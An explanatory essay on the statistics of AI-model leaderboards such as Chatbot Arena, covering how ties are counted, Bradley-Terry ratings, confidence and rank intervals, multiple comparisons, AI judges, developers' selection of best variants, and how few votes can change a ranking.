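If A wins 45 of 100 votes, B wins 30 and 25 are ties, counting each tie as half a win gives A 57.5%, while leaving ties out gives it 45 out of 75, or 60%. Counting ties as half-wins takes the leader's margin over 50% with ties left out and multiplies it by the share of votes that are not ties. Davidson's model gives the same result as leaving ties out, at least for a single pair, because the ratio of A's wins to B's is still π_A/π_B, the ratio of their strengths. For "both are bad" votes, LMSYS's early code gave each model half a point, as for an ordinary tie, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* gives each model zero, the same as a loss.

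Arena publishes its text leaderboard both with and without ties. In copies of the two tables from the same day in autumn 2026, the gap between the first and last of 421 models is 573 points with ties and 848 without. Removing ties widens the gaps at the top less, partly because ties made up 23% of the leader's votes, compared with 33% of the last model's. The best OpenAI model is 41 points behind the leader with ties and 50 without, so the leader's expected win rate against it is 55.9% with ties and 57.1% without.

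The way votes are collected can also change the share of ties. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it briefly turns into a contest between two models. If the user skips the choice, Arena discards the contest, so none of these votes are ties. As these votes make up a larger share of the total, rating gaps in the overall table should widen somewhat even if users' preferences stay the same.

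Tang and colleagues question whether a tie is evidence that two models are equally good. They compared four sequential rating systems on three sets of Arena votes, with and without updating the ratings after ties. Ignoring ties improved predictions of later results, including later ties, in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset. The improvements were small, averaging between 0.5% and 3% in relative terms for each system. For Elo on the search votes, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Randomly dropping the same number of votes didn't help, so the benefit didn't come simply from having fewer updates.

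They also found that ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, as judged by GPT-4.1 on 3,000 votes. The gap between the models' ratings made little difference. Ties were only 4% to 11% less likely among the widest tenth of gaps than elsewhere. This is consistent with both Rao-Kupper and Davidson, in which ties become rarer as the gap grows, because the predicted decline is slow. With the Rao-Kupper threshold from the 100-vote example, two equal models tie 26% of the time, and models 100 points apart tie 24% of the time.

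A stronger objection to the older rating models is that they use the same ν for every pair of AI models. Ameli and colleagues found that these rating models missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Their replacement lets each AI model contribute to the tie threshold of its pairs, which cut that error about a hundredfold. Some of this improvement comes simply from having more parameters, since the version they plot has 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs. The order of the top AI models hardly changed across the 12 rating methods they examined closely, although lower ranks moved more.

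The counts themselves are more useful to a buyer than any of these conversions. If raters preferred A on 45% of prompts, B on 30%, and neither on 25%, the buyer can see how often the choice of model makes a visible difference. That information is lost when the result is reduced to 57.5% (counting ties as half a win) or 60% (excluding ties). If only ratings are available, a comparison should at least use gaps calculated with the same treatment of ties.

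### One number per model

A Bradley-Terry rating assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every pairing, so the odds must multiply. If A beats B at 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at 4 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. These ratings can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, or a model that does unusually well against one particular rival.

In the three-model example A beat C only 7 times out of 10. To check whether that is a problem, compare the observed wins in each pair with the fitted ones:

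| Pair | Wins observed | Wins expected from the fit | Squared difference ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, 50 votes | 30 | 28.7 | 0.14 |
| B over C, 100 votes | 80 | 78.7 | 0.10 |
| A over C, 10 votes | 7 | 8.3 | 1.25 |

The variance is n × p × (1 − p), where p is the fitted win rate. The last column adds up to 1.5. If one number per model is enough to explain the votes, this total follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus the number of freely chosen strengths. Here that is 3 − 2 = 1, and the p-value is 0.22, so the mismatch could easily be chance. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, the total would be 15 and the p-value about 0.0001. The ratings would then be a compromise between inconsistent results from different pairings.

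When the assumption fails, the gap between two models depends on how much weight each pairing gets. Chiang and colleagues weight votes so that every pair counts equally, however often the site showed it. Arena introduced an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025 and says the scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. That is true if the goal is an average over equally weighted pairs, but other goals are also sensible. In the three-model example, equal weights reduce A's lead over B from 51 points to 25, because the ten votes between A and C now count as much as the hundred between B and C. Giving ten votes this much weight also makes the result noisier, and Arena reports that reweighting widened its intervals.

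The March version of GPT-4 had 1201 points and the June version 1152, so the fit predicted that users would prefer the March version 57% of the time. But the March version had left the site in June 2023, and the two had largely faced different opponents. LMSYS considered that users or their prompts might have changed since then, or that the March version had an unfair advantage because it hadn't faced the newer models. It brought the March version back and began collecting new votes, including on direct comparisons between the two. After 1,000 votes, the March version was still doing well. In the autumn 2026 table, the two OpenAI models with the original GPT-4's price and context length are 12 points apart, a predicted win rate of 51.7% for the higher-rated one. Both the votes and the method had changed by then, so it isn't clear which shrank the gap.

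Ameli and colleagues check this more broadly by plotting fitted and observed results for 25 leading models. The plain Bradley-Terry predictions are visibly off, but they would disagree with the observed win rates even if one strength per model were enough. This is because the observed rates count ties as non-wins, while Bradley-Terry requires the two models' win rates to add up to 100%. The Rao-Kupper model, which also has one strength per model but allows for ties, predicts the wins reasonably well. That is some evidence that using one strength per model is a fair approximation among the leading models.

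Someone choosing between two models can check the votes that compared them directly, with ties reported separately. A thousand votes that aren't ties measure a win rate near 50% to within about 3 percentage points, or 22 Elo points, without assuming anything about other pairings. If the direct result differs from the rating's prediction by much more than that, the direct result is the better guide, provided the votes came from similar users and prompts. Often there are too few direct votes. In the data to September 2024, only 42% of possible pairs had been compared directly, and those pairs averaged about 400 votes each. For the remaining pairs, the predicted win rate comes entirely from votes against other models.

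## Deciding from rating intervals whether two models differ

Arena prints a margin of error next to each rating. For example, 1526±10 means a 95% confidence interval from 1516 to 1536. Readers usually compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. This check misses many real differences when the reader has chosen the two models in advance, but it is closer to the right standard when the reader is scanning a table for any differences.

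### Where the margins come from

The bootstrap works much the same for votes as for test questions, except that the analyst redraws votes and refits the Bradley-Terry model each time, which makes it slow.

"Sandwich" standard errors come from a formula instead. The textbook formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, while the sandwich version measures how far the actual votes scatter around the fitted win rates. For a single pair of models with n votes and a fitted win rate p,

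H = n × p × (1 − p)

S = sum over all votes of (result − p)²

textbook variance = 1 / H

sandwich variance = S / H²

where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. With more models, H and S become matrices, and S stands between two copies of the inverse of H, hence the name. Take the earlier example in which A wins 45 votes, B wins 30 and 25 are ties. Then p is 0.575, H is 24.4 and S is 18.2. A's lead has a standard error of 35 Elo points by the textbook formula and 30 by the sandwich. The textbook formula expects every vote to be a win or a loss, but a tie lies close to p and adds almost nothing to S.

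In 2024 LMSYS compared the two methods by replaying 213,576 Chatbot Arena votes. The intervals often looked the same. Sandwich intervals were wider but more stable when there were few votes, and narrower when there were many, so LMSYS adopted them. They also stay valid in large samples when a single strength per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, although the ratings are then only the best available approximation.

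Arena-Rank, the current software, also uses a formula. LMArena lists this among the changes that made Arena-Rank more than 30 times faster than its predecessor. The program calculates a variance for each rating. In the sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a variance of 10.85, so its standard error is 3.3 points and its margin is 6.5 points.

A reader can roughly predict the margins from the vote counts. A model with n votes has a margin of about 680/√n Elo points if its opponents are equally strong, their ratings are known exactly, and there are no ties. On Arena's text table from mid-November 2026, the leader had 4,273 votes and the runner-up 20,779. The formula gives margins of 10.4 and 4.7, and the table shows 10 and 5.

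### Why two margins are not quite enough

As with two models on the same questions, the standard error of a gap between two ratings depends on their covariance:

standard error of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × Cov(A, B) )

Leaderboards don't usually print the covariance. It is rarely exactly zero, because all the ratings come from one fit. It also depends on how the analyst fixes the scale, which is an arbitrary choice because adding the same number to every rating leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If the analyst sets one model's rating to zero, for example, that model has no margin of error, and every other model's margin applies to the gap between its rating and that model's.

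The three invented models from the explanation of Bradley-Terry ratings show how much this can matter. A leads B by 51 points, and the votes are always the same. Only the fixed point changes:

| What the analyst fixes | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C | Standard error of A's lead over B, ignoring covariance | With covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's rating | ±117 | ±80 | 0 | 72 | 47 |
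| A's rating | 0 | ±93 | ±117 | 47 | 47 |
| The average of all three | ±65 | ±43 | ±59 | 40 | 47 |

Combining the two margins overstates the uncertainty in the lead when C is fixed and understates it when the average is fixed. The correct standard error of the lead is 47 points in every row.

Wang cites Chatbot Arena as a leaderboard whose error bars depend on one fixed baseline model. If the baseline has few votes, every other model's error bar widens, even though the gaps among those models are no less certain.

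This problem is probably small on Arena's main table. No model has a margin of zero, so Arena doesn't seem to fix a single model's rating. The margins are also close to what each model's own votes would produce. If the analyst fixes the average rating, a model's covariances with all the others add up to minus its own variance. That total is spread over hundreds of models, so a typical covariance is tiny. The covariance could still matter for two models that were compared with each other unusually often.

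### The top of the November table

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly leaderboard review from a Chinese technology news site, names the models at the top of the mid-November table. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1526±10, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1522±5, Muse Wonder with 1511±6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507±6. Dividing each margin by 1.96 gives the standard error, and treating the covariance as zero gives these results:

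| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | z | p-value | Leader's expected win rate | Score intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 50.6% | Overlap |
| First and third | 15 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 0.012 | 52.2% | Overlap |
| Second and third | 11 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.006 | 51.6% | Touch at 1517 |
| First and fourth | 19 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 52.7% | Separate |

The votes don't settle which of the two Gemini models is better. The 95% interval for their rating gap runs from −7 to +15 points, and with a flat prior the leader has about a 76% chance of being the better model. IT之家 calls them joint first, which is fair if it means "undecided". That doesn't mean they are equally good, because the data are also compatible with a 15-point lead.

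The intervals of the first- and third-place models overlap by a point, from 1516 to 1517, but a rating gap as large as theirs would arise by chance only about once in 85 comparisons of equal models. The lead is still small, since voters would prefer the leader's answer on only 52.2% of prompts.

Neither approximation is likely to change this conclusion. Arena rounds scores and margins to whole points, so the true z-score for first against third could be between about 2.2 and 2.9. The correlation between the errors in the two ratings would have to be below −0.74 to bring the z-score below 1.96.

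### What the overlap rule tests

Let m_A and m_B be the two margins. Under the overlap rule, two models differ if the gap between their ratings is larger than m_A + m_B. With zero covariance, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than √(m_A² + m_B²), which is a lower threshold. For the first and third models the thresholds are 16 and 11.7 points, so their gap of 15 points is significant even though their intervals overlap.

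The no-overlap rule is strictest when the margins are equal. If two such intervals just touch, the gap between the ratings has a z-score of 2.77 and a p-value of 0.006. The second and third models are close to this case. With equal margins, a gap that an ordinary test would detect 80% of the time has only about a 51% chance of producing separate intervals. If one margin is much wider than the other, the rule and the ordinary test require almost the same gap.

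If two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, the gap between their ratings is significant at the 5% level, whatever the covariance of their errors, because the standard error of the gap can't exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors. So although the overlap rule can miss a difference, any difference it declares in a single comparison is also significant under the ordinary test.

People also apply the rule inconsistently. IT之家 says that gaps within the error range count as ties, but it describes Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on Arena's front-end web development ranking as clear. The ratings were 1838±21 and 1815±12, so the intervals overlap. The difference has a z-score of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.06. Fable is probably ahead, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the difference between first and third place on the text table.

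### Rank spread

Arena converts the intervals into a range of possible ranks for each model, which it calls the rank spread:

best rank of M = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank of M = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

(Arena's wording of the second formula omits "other", but without that word the formula would count M itself, because M's upper end is always above its own lower end.) The best rank is the rank M would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. The worst rank is the rank it would have in the reverse case.

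The November leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lies entirely above it, so its best rank is 1. Two other models have intervals with upper ends above 1516, at 1527 and 1517, so its worst rank is 3. The fourth model's interval runs from 1501 to 1513. The intervals of the first two models lie entirely above it, so its best rank is 3, and its worst rank is 10.

Arena says that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". By this wording, the first and fourth models are tied, because their spreads, 1–3 and 3–10, share rank 3. But their score intervals don't overlap, and the z-score is 3.2.

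The leader and the fourth model can both rank third, but in different scenarios. The leader is third if the second and third models are both truly ahead of it. The fourth model is third if it is ahead of every model except the first two. In both scenarios the leader is ahead of the fourth model. A rank spread reasonably describes one model's position, but a comparison of two models should use their scores.

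### Many comparisons at once

The overlap rule's strictness is useful when a reader searches a whole table for differences. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, with equal margins and independent errors, testing every pair at the 5% level gives a 63% chance that at least one pair will look significantly different. Requiring that the two intervals not overlap lowers that chance to 15%. The rule works as a rough correction for multiple comparisons, but it doesn't adjust for the number of models, so the risk of a false difference grows as the table gets longer.

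Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, however many tests there are. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method accepts some errors and limits their expected share among the declared differences to 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k smallest significant. (Its standard guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of dependence, which pairs that share a model don't necessarily satisfy.)

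The top ten models in the November table show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | Pairs separated, of 45 | First and third | First and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair tested at 5% | 27 | Different | Different |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 25 | Different | Different |
| Holm | 16 | Undecided | Different |
| Separate score intervals | 16 | Undecided | Different |
| Separate rank spreads | 4 | Undecided | Undecided |

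Holm's method and the overlap rule separate the same 16 pairs. This is partly luck, because the difference between the first and fourth models passes Holm's test only narrowly. Comparing rank spreads is far stricter than either and leaves 41 of the 45 pairs tied.

The right rule depends on how many pairs of models the reader is comparing. A company that had already narrowed its choice to Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder is making one comparison and can use the p-value of 0.012. A journalist who searches the top ten for differences worth reporting is making 45 comparisons, and should treat the same pair as undecided. Neither calculation accounts for selection before the models entered the table, such as a developer testing several private variants and publishing the best.

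Another approach is to widen the intervals until they are all likely to contain the true values at once. For ten models with equal, independent errors, the intervals for all 45 gaps need to extend about 3.16 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. A more general method, based on the chi-squared distribution, covers every possible combination of the ratings but needs 4.11 standard errors. LMSYS used the chi-squared method in 2024 for its approximate ranks. It noted that a ranking technically needs such a correction, because a model's rank depends on every model's score. Since the correction also widens the intervals, LMSYS published both corrected and uncorrected ones.

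### Confidence intervals for ranks

Arena's rank spreads use the ordinary 95% intervals, so they may not contain a model's true rank 95% of the time. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, construct rank intervals with guaranteed coverage. For each model, they test whether it is worse than each of the others and whether it is better, and apply Holm's method to each of these two sets of tests at half the allowed error. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

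They compared this method with a bootstrap that ranks the models again in each redraw and takes the middle range of each model's ranks as its interval. In simulations without ties, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time. When some models were truly equal, this fell to 66%, while the Holm intervals stayed at 98%. The bootstrap redraws from the observed data, so a model that came first by luck among equally good models tends to come first in the redraws too.

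Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to 45 models from a public set of Arena votes, using the covariances of the ratings. The resulting rank intervals were closer to Arena's rank spreads than the theory might suggest. By their published figures, the two ranges are identical for 23 models, and the Holm interval is wider for 21 and narrower for one. The differences are mostly one or two ranks at either end.

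The one exception shows how Holm's method works. Magistral Medium came last, with a rating interval of 878 to 903, and Mistral Small 3.1 came 43rd, with 900 to 920. The intervals overlap, so Magistral's rank spread is 43–45. Holm's method narrows this to a rank interval of 44–45, because its threshold loosens with each model confirmed as better than Magistral. After 42 clearly better models, a z-score of about 2.4 is enough to confirm Mistral Small too. Mistral Small's own rank interval is still 41–45, which doesn't count Magistral as worse. In that set of tests, Magistral has the strongest evidence of being worse, so it is tested against the strictest threshold, and the difference is too small to pass.

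The same gap can therefore count for one model's interval but not for the other's. This is allowed because the guarantee covers each model separately. Neuhof and Benjamini note that that guarantee is not enough for someone who picks a model because of its position in the ranking.

The rank intervals are mainly meant for summarising leaderboards that cover many tasks. The paper uses the quantiles of a model's rank intervals across all tasks to predict its rank on a new task of the same kind. More data per task makes the rank on that task more certain, but the prediction stays wide if the model's true rank varies between tasks. The paper compares 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects. High-school macroeconomics separated the models into clear groups, while in abstract algebra the intervals overlapped almost completely. An average over all subjects would hide this difference. The intervals don't show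 how large the gaps between models are, so the paper recommends printing the scores alongside them.

### Guarantees for the whole ranking, with help from an AI judge

A guarantee for all models at once is more useful to someone who wants to name the best one. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, obtain it in four steps:

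1. Calculate the gap between every pair of models and its standard error, using the full covariance matrix.
2. Simulate many sets of errors with the same covariances. In each set, record the largest error in any gap, measured in standard errors.
3. Take the value that this largest error stays below in 95% of the simulations, and use it instead of 1.96 for every interval.
4. Certify one model as better than another if the interval for their gap is entirely above zero, and count the certified results to get each model's best and worst rank.

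With enough votes, there is at least a 95% chance that every certified statement is correct, including ones such as "this model is in the top three". The intervals are no wider than necessary because the simulation uses the actual covariances.

Such a guarantee needs a lot of votes. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. Sargent and colleagues propose supplementing the votes with an AI judge, a language model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Their method, PP-Rank, first estimates the ratings from the judge's predictions on many prompts that nobody has voted on. It then uses the human votes to measure the judge's error and correct the estimate, giving the judge less weight the less informative it is.

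To test this, they used about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten models. Each trial had 10,000 simulated votes and another 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. In one experiment, they tried to certify the best model and rule out the other nine. With randomly chosen pairs and no judge, this succeeded in 38% of trials. Directing votes to pairs involving models that might still be the best raised the success rate to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. In a separate experiment, the judge made the rating intervals 19% narrower, about as much as 50% more votes would.

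Directing votes towards certain pairs can distort the ratings, so PP-Rank uses the same kind of reweighting as Arena to make every pair count equally. In one test, nine tenths of the votes went to pairs among the current top five. Without reweighting, intervals that should have contained the true gap 90% of the time did so only 40% of the time for the worst-affected pair. The figure was 88% with reweighting, whether or not the judge was also used, and 0% when relying on the judge alone.

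Sargent and colleagues simulated all the human votes in these experiments with a reward model, a model trained to score answers as people would. Such a model may be easier for an AI judge to predict than real voters, and the benefit depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In a second simulation, PP-Rank matched the precision of votes alone at 53% lower cost with a perfect judge and 14% lower cost with a mediocre one, but it saved almost nothing with an uninformative one.

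## What a leaderboard's intervals leave out

The margin of error beside an Arena rating shows how much the rating would typically change by chance if the site collected the same number of new votes, from similar users with similar prompts, and fitted the same formula, which gives each model a single strength. It doesn't cover a developer's choice of which variant to release, a change in the voters or their prompts, or the mistakes of an AI judge used in place of voters. Any of these can plausibly move a rating by more than the 4 points between first and second place in the mid-November table.

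### The best of several variants

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all equally good, and obtains a rating for each with a standard error of 5 points. The ratings scatter around the same true value, and the developer releases the variant with the highest one. On average, the highest of N such ratings exceeds the true value by

expected overstatement = SE × ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

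where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative version. For ten variants the integral is 1.54, so the released variant looks about 7.7 points better than it is.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected overstatement, SE of 5 points | Chance that the winner's whole 95% interval is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 5% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 12% |
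| 10 | 7.7 | 22% |
| 27 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 11.2 | 72% |

When variants differ in quality, as they usually do, picking the highest-rated one also finds a better model. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-rated of ten variants appears 10.9 points above the average, and half of that lead is luck. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the apparent lead is 32 points, of which only 2 are luck.

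*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that developers could select in this way. The researchers found 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

How much this helps is disputed. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but the detailed account gives about 50 points for 20. The variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and 27 to produce the second. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result isn't evidence about the real site because the researchers chose this spread. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking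 to zero as new votes arrive.

The 11-point bias is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a fifth of them ties, a rating has a standard error of about 5.7 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high. LMArena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points is nearly three times the November gap between first and second place. If the site pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks only as new votes accumulate. Another 3,000 would halve it, and it would take about 30,000 new votes to reduce it to 1 point. Excluding the votes that guided the selection would remove it immediately.

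Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after the release. This alerts readers but doesn't correct the score. Arena can also discard early votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 21 points each, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap and complained that the paper had left them out, though the paper's text does give them. The 17-point gap has a standard error of about 15 and a p-value of 0.27, so it is ordinary noise for margins of that size. A developer who entered two copies and kept the better score would still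 gain 6 points on average.

Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap has a p-value of about 0.03, so at least some of it is probably real. New votes won't remove the real part, but a variant chosen on Arena votes suits Arena's users and may have no advantage elsewhere. Training on Arena data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of that data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so this result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site.

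LMArena makes the stronger argument about the size of the luck, and the identical copies are not evidence against its intervals. But the central complaint still holds, because selection raises published scores and readers can't correct for it without knowing how many variants a developer tried. LMArena says that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it publishes results only for publicly available models. Readers therefore can't see how many variants were discarded.

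### How few votes decide the order

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's order. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In each of those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to a far weaker one.

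This mostly shows that the two models were almost level, not that the ratings were worthless. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times, and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. Removing 1% at random moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. With at least a thousand votes per model, that is about one Elo point or less. A lead that small would not be statistically significant on any test.

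Targeted removal and sampling error also depend differently on the number of votes. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents,

standard error of the rating ≈ 347 / √n

rise from removing one loss ≈ 347 / n

Removing 1% of a model's votes, all of them losses, raises its rating by about 3.5 points whether it has 1,000 votes or 100,000. The standard error, however, falls from 11 points with 1,000 votes to 1.1 with 100,000. More votes therefore make a lead more certain without much increasing the share of votes that must be removed to overturn it. In the comparison with 40,000 direct votes, split 20,290 to 19,710, the lead has a z-score of 2.9, yet removing 581 of the leader's wins, about 1.5% of all votes, reverses it. When only two models are compared, the share that must be removed is the winner's margin. The check therefore mainly measures the size of a gap and adds little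 evidence about whether chance produced it.

Percentages of the whole dataset make a ranking look more fragile than it is, because most votes involve neither of the two models. Overturning the November leader's 4-point lead would take roughly 50 of its 4,273 votes, which is 1.2% of them but only 0.0005% of the 9.2 million votes on the site.

The results for other datasets fit this reading:

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals that change first place |
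|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because experts judged carefully designed prompts. But it also compares only six models, so each pair has a larger share of the votes, which would make the ranking sturdier too. A wide gap at the top would have the same effect. When the researchers removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader took dropping 38 votes instead of two. Basketball results don't depend on careless voters, yet dropping 17 of 109,892 games still changes the leader.

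Intervals give limited protection against small changes in the votes. Changing the group of models that share first place under overlapping intervals took 29 votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, set a stricter condition, that the 23rd model had to move above the 22nd with no overlap between their intervals. This took 19 removals, compared with two for a simple swap, at a boundary they picked because it was the easiest to change in this way.

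These counts may not be the smallest possible, because both groups used approximate searches. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five removals to change the leader, and on WebDev Arena they needed 179 where Huang and colleagues needed 18. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found the ranking as a whole more stable. When they chose votes to disrupt it as much as possible, removing thirty reversed the order of only about 6 of the 2,016 pairs of models and flipping thirty reversed about 15, while random changes had almost no effect.

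Removing an entire model had a larger effect. Removing the most influential one, which took part in 6.2% of the contests, changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by ten places. If a single strength per model described the votes perfectly, removing those contests would only add noise to the estimates. Retiring a model from the site is a smaller change, since its old votes usually stay in the fit.

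The two-vote result is most useful for finding votes to inspect. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer the losing answer in each pair. They also note that ordinary intervals assume votes are independent, though one person may cast many. Their check doesn't need that assumption. An unusual vote may still be correct, and deleting only the unusual votes that hurt one model will bias the ratings.

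### When the pool of votes changes

The chat votes Arena has counted since 12 May 2026 come from its direct mode. Arena says users in this mode pick a model and normally don't vote. In March, Arena began turning 10% of these sessions into contests between two randomly chosen models, and in the month after 12 May it gradually added the votes from March to May.

The new votes are cast after a conversation has already begun, and the prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Besides the bias towards the left-hand model, Arena found that users favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers.

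To correct for both biases, Arena added two terms to the Bradley-Terry fit on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. In outline, the formula becomes

log-odds that the left model wins = x_left − x_right + a × D + b × S

where D is 1 for a contest from a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if only the left model shares a company with the earlier answers, −1 if only the right model does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates a and b along with the strengths. LMSYS (2024) had already used extra terms of this kind to correct for answer length and formatting.

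Arena's announcement doesn't give the size of either bias, but a hypothetical example shows which one matters more. Suppose each gives the favoured model 52% of the votes against an equal rival, equivalent to 14 Elo points. The left-hand advantage largely cancels out if every model appears on the left about half the time. The company advantage doesn't cancel out, because some companies' models are much more popular in direct chats. If that advantage applied to 20% of a model's votes, it would add about 3 points to the model's rating if uncorrected.

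A single coefficient removes only the average effect. If the users of one company's models are especially loyal to its style, some of their preference will remain in the ratings. It is also debatable whether this preference is a bias. It is for someone who wants to predict an average user's choices, but a company whose staff already work with one developer's models may want to keep it in the ratings.

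The correction also leaves the new mix of prompts in place. Suppose A leads B by 5 points in ordinary contests and trails by 15 in contests from direct chats. If the direct-chat contests make up 10% of the votes, A is about 3 points ahead overall. If they make up 30%, A is 1 point behind, although neither model has changed. The extra votes do make the intervals narrower, as Arena says, but they also change the average being estimated.

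Other changes have been smaller or harder to measure. In September 2025 Arena began excluding users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently. Arena reported that the January revision changed ranks very little, though scores could shift more for models with few votes. Anyone comparing a model's April and June ratings should therefore check the changelog before attributing a difference to changes in the competition.

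### When an AI model does the judging

Many rankings use a language model as the judge instead of human votes. The usual interval then describes how much the rating would vary with different prompts, but not with a different judge. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) report that Gemini 2.5's win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard was 79.0% ± 2 with one judge and 49.1% ± 2.5 with another. On the Elo scale, the two results are about 236 points apart, while their margins are only about 20 points each.

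To measure the error more systematically, they had eight AI judges assess about 25,000 Arena contests among 55 models. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the answers shown in both orders, and the answer with the higher average won. The resulting rankings mostly matched the human ones, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But the ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge.

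Every judge stretched the scale, on average rating strong models too high and weak ones too low. Suppose people prefer A's answer to B's on 64% of prompts, which corresponds to 100 Elo points. A judge that reliably picks the slightly better answer might choose A on 75%, and the gap becomes 191 points. Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to counting a score of 9 against 8 as the same full win as 8 against 2. Their remedy replaces the win or loss with a probability,

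P(A preferred) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−βs) )

where s is the difference between the judge's scores and β is a fitted constant. Feeding these probabilities into the usual Bradley-Terry fit reduced the average error to 17.9 points.

A bootstrap can't detect this kind of error. The judge's preferences are the same in every redraw, so the redrawn ratings cluster tightly around the wrong value. Kargi and Salinas estimate the error from other models instead, with a method called conformal prediction:

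1. For every model that has a human rating, divide the judge's error by the bootstrap standard error.
2. Find the value q that about 90% of these ratios stay below.
3. For a new model, extend the interval q standard errors on either side of the judge's rating.

Without the probability correction, the median width of these 90% intervals was between 132 and 261 points, depending on the judge. With about 900 contests per model, random variation in the votes alone would give a width of roughly 38 points. The correction made the intervals much narrower. Even so, an average error of 17.9 points per rating is large compared with the gaps between leading models. Some of that error may cancel in a comparison of two similar models if the judge misrates both in the same way.

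The 90% guarantee is an average over new models that resemble the earlier ones. It may not hold for a model stronger than all 55, particularly if the judge's error grows with model strength. The guarantee also applies only to the published human rating, which has its own sampling error and selection effects.

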